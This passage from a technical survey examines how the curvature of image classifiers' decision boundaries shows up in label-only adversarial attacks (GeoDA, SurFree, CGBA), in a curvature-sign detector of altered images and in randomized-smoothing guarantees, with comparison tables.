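Paiton and colleagues found that training affected curvature much more than architecture did, but both of their CIFAR-10 architectures were convolutional networks with skip connections. The two adversarially trained networks also differed in their training settings, so a small effect of architecture is hard to isolate. Paiton and colleagues list larger comparisons between architectures as future work.

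Comparing networks on slices through their decision boundaries takes less computation. A slice can show whether two networks have boundaries in similar places, but most slices miss the few strongly curved directions. *Can neural nets learn the same model twice?* (Somepalli and others, 2022), which Humayun and colleagues cite, uses decision boundaries to study how reproducible trained networks are.

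Adding vision transformers would extend the comparison to the architecture least like convolutional networks. Attention can curve their boundaries by itself because it multiplies quantities computed from the image. For example, if F contains the product (w·x)(u·x), the Hessian of F contains wuᵀ + uwᵀ, even though each factor is linear in x.

None of the principal-curvature measurements by Fawzi, Poole, Paiton and their colleagues included a transformer. Melamed and colleagues did test one, Swin-L, but they measured how the gradient changes along an attack, not how the boundary bends along its tangent directions.

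## What attacks, detectors and guarantees built on boundary shape reveal

Some attacks, detectors and guarantees assume that the decision boundary has a certain shape, so how well they work is indirect evidence about that shape. Several have been tested on ImageNet networks, for which direct measurements of curvature are scarce. A method can succeed even if its assumption is only roughly true, so comparing two methods with different assumptions is more informative than seeing either one succeed.

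### Attacks that assume a flat boundary

A label-only attack sends images, called queries, to a network and receives only the predicted labels, not the scores or gradients. It starts from a wrongly labelled image, often far from the original image, and searches for boundary points closer and closer to the original. Assuming a shape for the boundary saves queries because the attack can then predict where a closer point will be.

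The attack *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) treats the boundary as a plane. It adds small random changes to a boundary point and estimates the plane's normal from the resulting labels. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such attacks, describes GeoDA as exploiting low mean curvature. But estimating the normal tests flatness only over very short distances. A later attack, CGBA, estimates it with random changes of about 0.0002 per colour value. On CIFAR-10 these changes have a length of 0.011, a ninth of a typical margin. A boundary with curvature 1 in twenty directions would depart from its tangent plane by only 0.0000004 over such a change.

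GeoDA's convergence theorem allows the boundary to be curved. With unlimited queries, the attack reaches the nearest boundary point if κr < 1, where r is the margin and κ is the curvature under the largest-ball definition. For r = 0.1, a curvature of 5 meets this condition, although the boundary then departs from its tangent plane by about r/4 at a sideways distance of r.

If the boundary were exactly flat, its normal would be the same everywhere, and GeoDA would do best by spending every query on a single estimate of it. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this strategy did worst. Repeating the estimate at boundary points successively closer to the image worked better, which suggests that the normal changes noticeably between the starting point and the point nearest the image.

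*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) also assumes that the boundary is a plane, but doesn't estimate the plane's normal. In a two-dimensional slice through the image and a known boundary point, a flat boundary would appear as a straight line. A circle whose diameter joins the image and the known point would meet that line again at the line's closest point to the image, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. If the boundary is flat, the label also changes at most once along each half of the circle. Maho and colleagues argue that repeated searches would also work on a smooth convex boundary, so SurFree's success doesn't show that the boundary is flat.

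### Any wrong class or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen one. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) compared both kinds using two versions of their attack. CGBA searches along SurFree's semicircle, in a slice that contains the estimated normal. If the boundary is flat, this finds the boundary point in the slice that is closest to the image. CGBA-H uses the semicircle only to find a point with the required label, then searches along the straight line from there back to the image, which suits a strongly curved boundary better.

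The table gives the median distance from the image to the boundary point found, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the normal but doesn't model the boundary's shape explicitly:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| Untargeted: GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| Untargeted: SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
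| Untargeted: CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| Untargeted: CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 |
| Targeted: HopSkipJumpAttack | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| Targeted: CGBA | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| Targeted: CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

GeoDA's results are weak evidence about flatness. With 20,000 queries it did worse than HopSkipJumpAttack here, but Rahmati and colleagues had found the opposite on a ResNet-50, where GeoDA's distance was 1.01 and HopSkipJumpAttack's was 1.85. On a CIFAR-10 network, GeoDA's distance was still 1.116 with 20,000 queries, while SurFree, which also treats the boundary as a plane, reached 0.140. GeoDA moves straight along its estimated normal, so an error in the estimate lengthens the path even if the boundary is flat.

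CGBA and CGBA-H make a better comparison because they estimate the normal in the same way and differ mainly in how they search. They were almost equally good in untargeted attacks, but in targeted attacks with 1,000 queries, CGBA's distance was 41% longer than CGBA-H's. The difference was also 41% on a vision transformer, which is some evidence that the contrast isn't specific to convolutional networks. Reza and colleagues also plotted slices of the boundary for five attacks of each kind. The boundary was gently curved in the untargeted slices but sharply curved in the targeted ones, where it enclosed only a narrow region with the required label.

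CGBA's disadvantage shrinks as the attack gets closer to the image. On one CIFAR-10 network, its targeted distance was 2.012 after 1,000 queries, compared with 1.257 for CGBA-H. After 20,000 queries, CGBA was slightly ahead, at 0.247 compared with 0.251 for CGBA-H. Reza and colleagues explain that the boundary looks flatter from the image as the attack finds closer points. The same curvature matters less over a shorter distance, so the boundary can look flatter even if its curvature doesn't fall.

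Corners may explain part of the contrast between targeted and untargeted attacks. The region for a chosen label borders many other classes, and its boundary can turn sharply where two of these borders meet, even if each border is flat. Borders between two wrong classes don't affect an untargeted attack. Reza and colleagues point out that the region for a chosen label is wider in the search slice with ten classes than with ImageNet's 1,000, which fits CGBA's better targeted results on CIFAR-10.

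### Estimating curvature from labels

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) extends CGBA by fitting a circle to the boundary in each slice. The attack draws a circle through two known boundary points, searches for a boundary point closer to the image, and calculates the curvature from that point's position. It doesn't record the curvature's sign, so the result doesn't show whether the boundary bends towards or away from the image.

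The formula contains only angles, so its result has no unit of length. It is the curvature multiplied by the distance from the image to the current boundary point. The table converts the averages that Sun reports for standard networks from logarithms and also divides them by the middle of each distance range, which gives a rough curvature in ordinary units:

| Distance from image | Targeted, curvature × distance | Untargeted, curvature × distance | Targeted, curvature | Untargeted, curvature |
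|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0–1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1–2 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2–3 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 3–4 | 3.2 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, 0–10 | 9.3 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, 10–20 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet, 20–30 | 19 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet, 30–40 | 26 | 0.41 | 0.7 | 0.01 |

On both datasets, the boundary curves more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones, as Reza and colleagues had inferred. For untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the product of curvature and distance falls almost fivefold from the farthest range to the nearest, but the curvature itself hardly changes. The boundary therefore looks flatter at close range mainly because the distance is shorter.

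The absolute values are much less certain. Within the search slice, the estimated normal was typically 38 to 48 degrees off, and a slice that misses the true normal makes the boundary look more curved than it is. In a separate test on a standard CIFAR-10 network with partly different settings, the average product at distances of 1 to 2 was between 4.4 and 6.0, several times the 0.53 in the table. This average fell as the attack used more queries to estimate the normal.

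Sun also compared standard networks with ones built to resist attacks. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at distances of 1 to 2, the product was 0.53 for the standard WideResNet and between 0.04 and 0.19 for seven robust ones. Within the robust group, more robust networks did not always have a lower product. The most robust network, with 83.68% accuracy under attack, had a slightly higher product than one with 78.80%. Three ImageNet networks trained to handle ordinary image damage, such as blur, were only a little flatter than the standard one.

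These comparisons are made at equal distances from the image, but a distance of 1 to 2 can be more than ten margins for a standard network and only one or two for a robust one, so they cover different parts of the networks' boundaries. Sun also warns against treating curvature as a measure of how easily an attack succeeds, because untargeted attacks progress faster even though their boundaries are flatter.

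Guiding the attack with the fitted circle improved it only slightly. After 1,000 queries in targeted attacks on ImageNet, the mean distance was 62.78, compared with 63.91 for CGBA-H. A circle may be a better local model than a straight line, but such a small gain is weak evidence that the boundary is circular.

### A detector based on the sign of curvature

Fawzi and colleagues detected altered images from the sign of the decision boundary's mean curvature, which is usually negative near natural images and positive near minimally altered ones. Their detector estimates the mean curvature at the image for each rival class, averages the results, and classifies the image as altered if the average exceeds a threshold. It then uses the rival class with the highest curvature as its estimate of the original label.

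They tested it on three ImageNet networks, using images minimally altered by DeepFool. With the best threshold, the detector was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. With the threshold at zero, it recovered the original labels of 92% of altered images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. It needed no training on altered images and did better than SafetyNet, an earlier detector.

These results confirm that the sign of the curvature differs between clean and altered images, but not that the boundary tends to bend one way overall. As explained earlier, choosing the boundary point nearest an image favours negative curvature, so the sign would tend to reverse even if the boundary had no preferred direction.

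Closeness to the boundary could also help the detector. It measures curvature at the image itself, and a minimally altered image lies almost on the boundary, while most clean images are further away. Testing the detector on clean images equally close to the boundary would separate the effect of the curvature's sign from that of distance.

Fawzi and colleagues' detector became less accurate when they made the perturbations two or five times as long, because it relies on the shape of the boundary close to the image. They didn't test it against an attacker who knows about it, so its detection rates don't show that it would work against one. Such an attacker could go further past the boundary, or cross it where it bends towards the original image, so that the curvature measured from the other side is negative, as it is for most clean images. Either approach might require a longer perturbation,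 but the published results don't show how much longer.

### Randomized smoothing and the half-space

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without assuming anything about the boundary. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, lets a network label each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the correct class gets a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

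σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority label. Here σ is again the noise level and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the votes, the guaranteed distance is 0.58.

Ford and colleagues used the same half-space formula to predict the distance to the nearest error. Here it gives a guarantee, which applies to the vote rather than to the underlying network. The guarantee holds because, of all regions that contain a share p of the noisy copies, a half-space loses votes fastest when the image moves. The majority therefore changes at exactly the guaranteed distance if the network's region is a half-space, and at that distance or farther if the region has any other shape.

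The constant-curvature model from the discussion of random noise gives an idea of how much shape matters. On a curved boundary, the sideways part of the noise changes the distance to the boundary by a random amount, which costs votes in the same way as extra noise along the normal. If the principal curvatures are κᵢ, the guaranteed distance is approximately the real distance divided by

√(1 + σ²Σκᵢ²/2).

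Because the curvatures are squared, positive and negative ones don't cancel as they do in the mean. For a boundary with curvature 1 in ten directions, −1 in ten others and zero in the rest, the formula gives:

| Noise level σ | Guaranteed distance as a share of the real one |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 53% |
| 1.00 | 30% |

Flat boundaries can also produce a gap between the guaranteed radius and the distance at which the majority label changes. If the correct region lies between two parallel planes, each 2σ from the image, the guaranteed radius is 1.69σ, but the majority label changes only at about 2σ. The gap therefore measures how far the region differs from a half-space, not how strongly its boundary curves.

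An attack on the vote gives an upper limit on the real distance to the boundary, and the guarantee gives a lower limit. If an attack succeeds just beyond the guaranteed distance, the real distance must be close to the guaranteed one, as it would be for a half-space. A wide gap is harder to interpret, because the attack may have missed a closer error, or the guarantee may be low because the number of votes is limited. With 100,000 votes and 99.9% confidence, the guarantee can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if every vote is correct.

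Smoothing usually requires training on noisy images, and the fixed curvatures in the table are also unrealistic for networks trained this way. Sun measured four such CIFAR-10 networks from Cohen and colleagues. At distances of 1 to 2, the product of curvature and distance was 0.52 for σ = 0.25, 0.23 for σ = 0.5 and 0.10 for σ = 1, so the curvature roughly halved each time the noise level doubled. If the principal curvatures fell in the same way, σ²Σκᵢ² would stay about the same, and stronger noise would not widen the gap as much as the table suggests.
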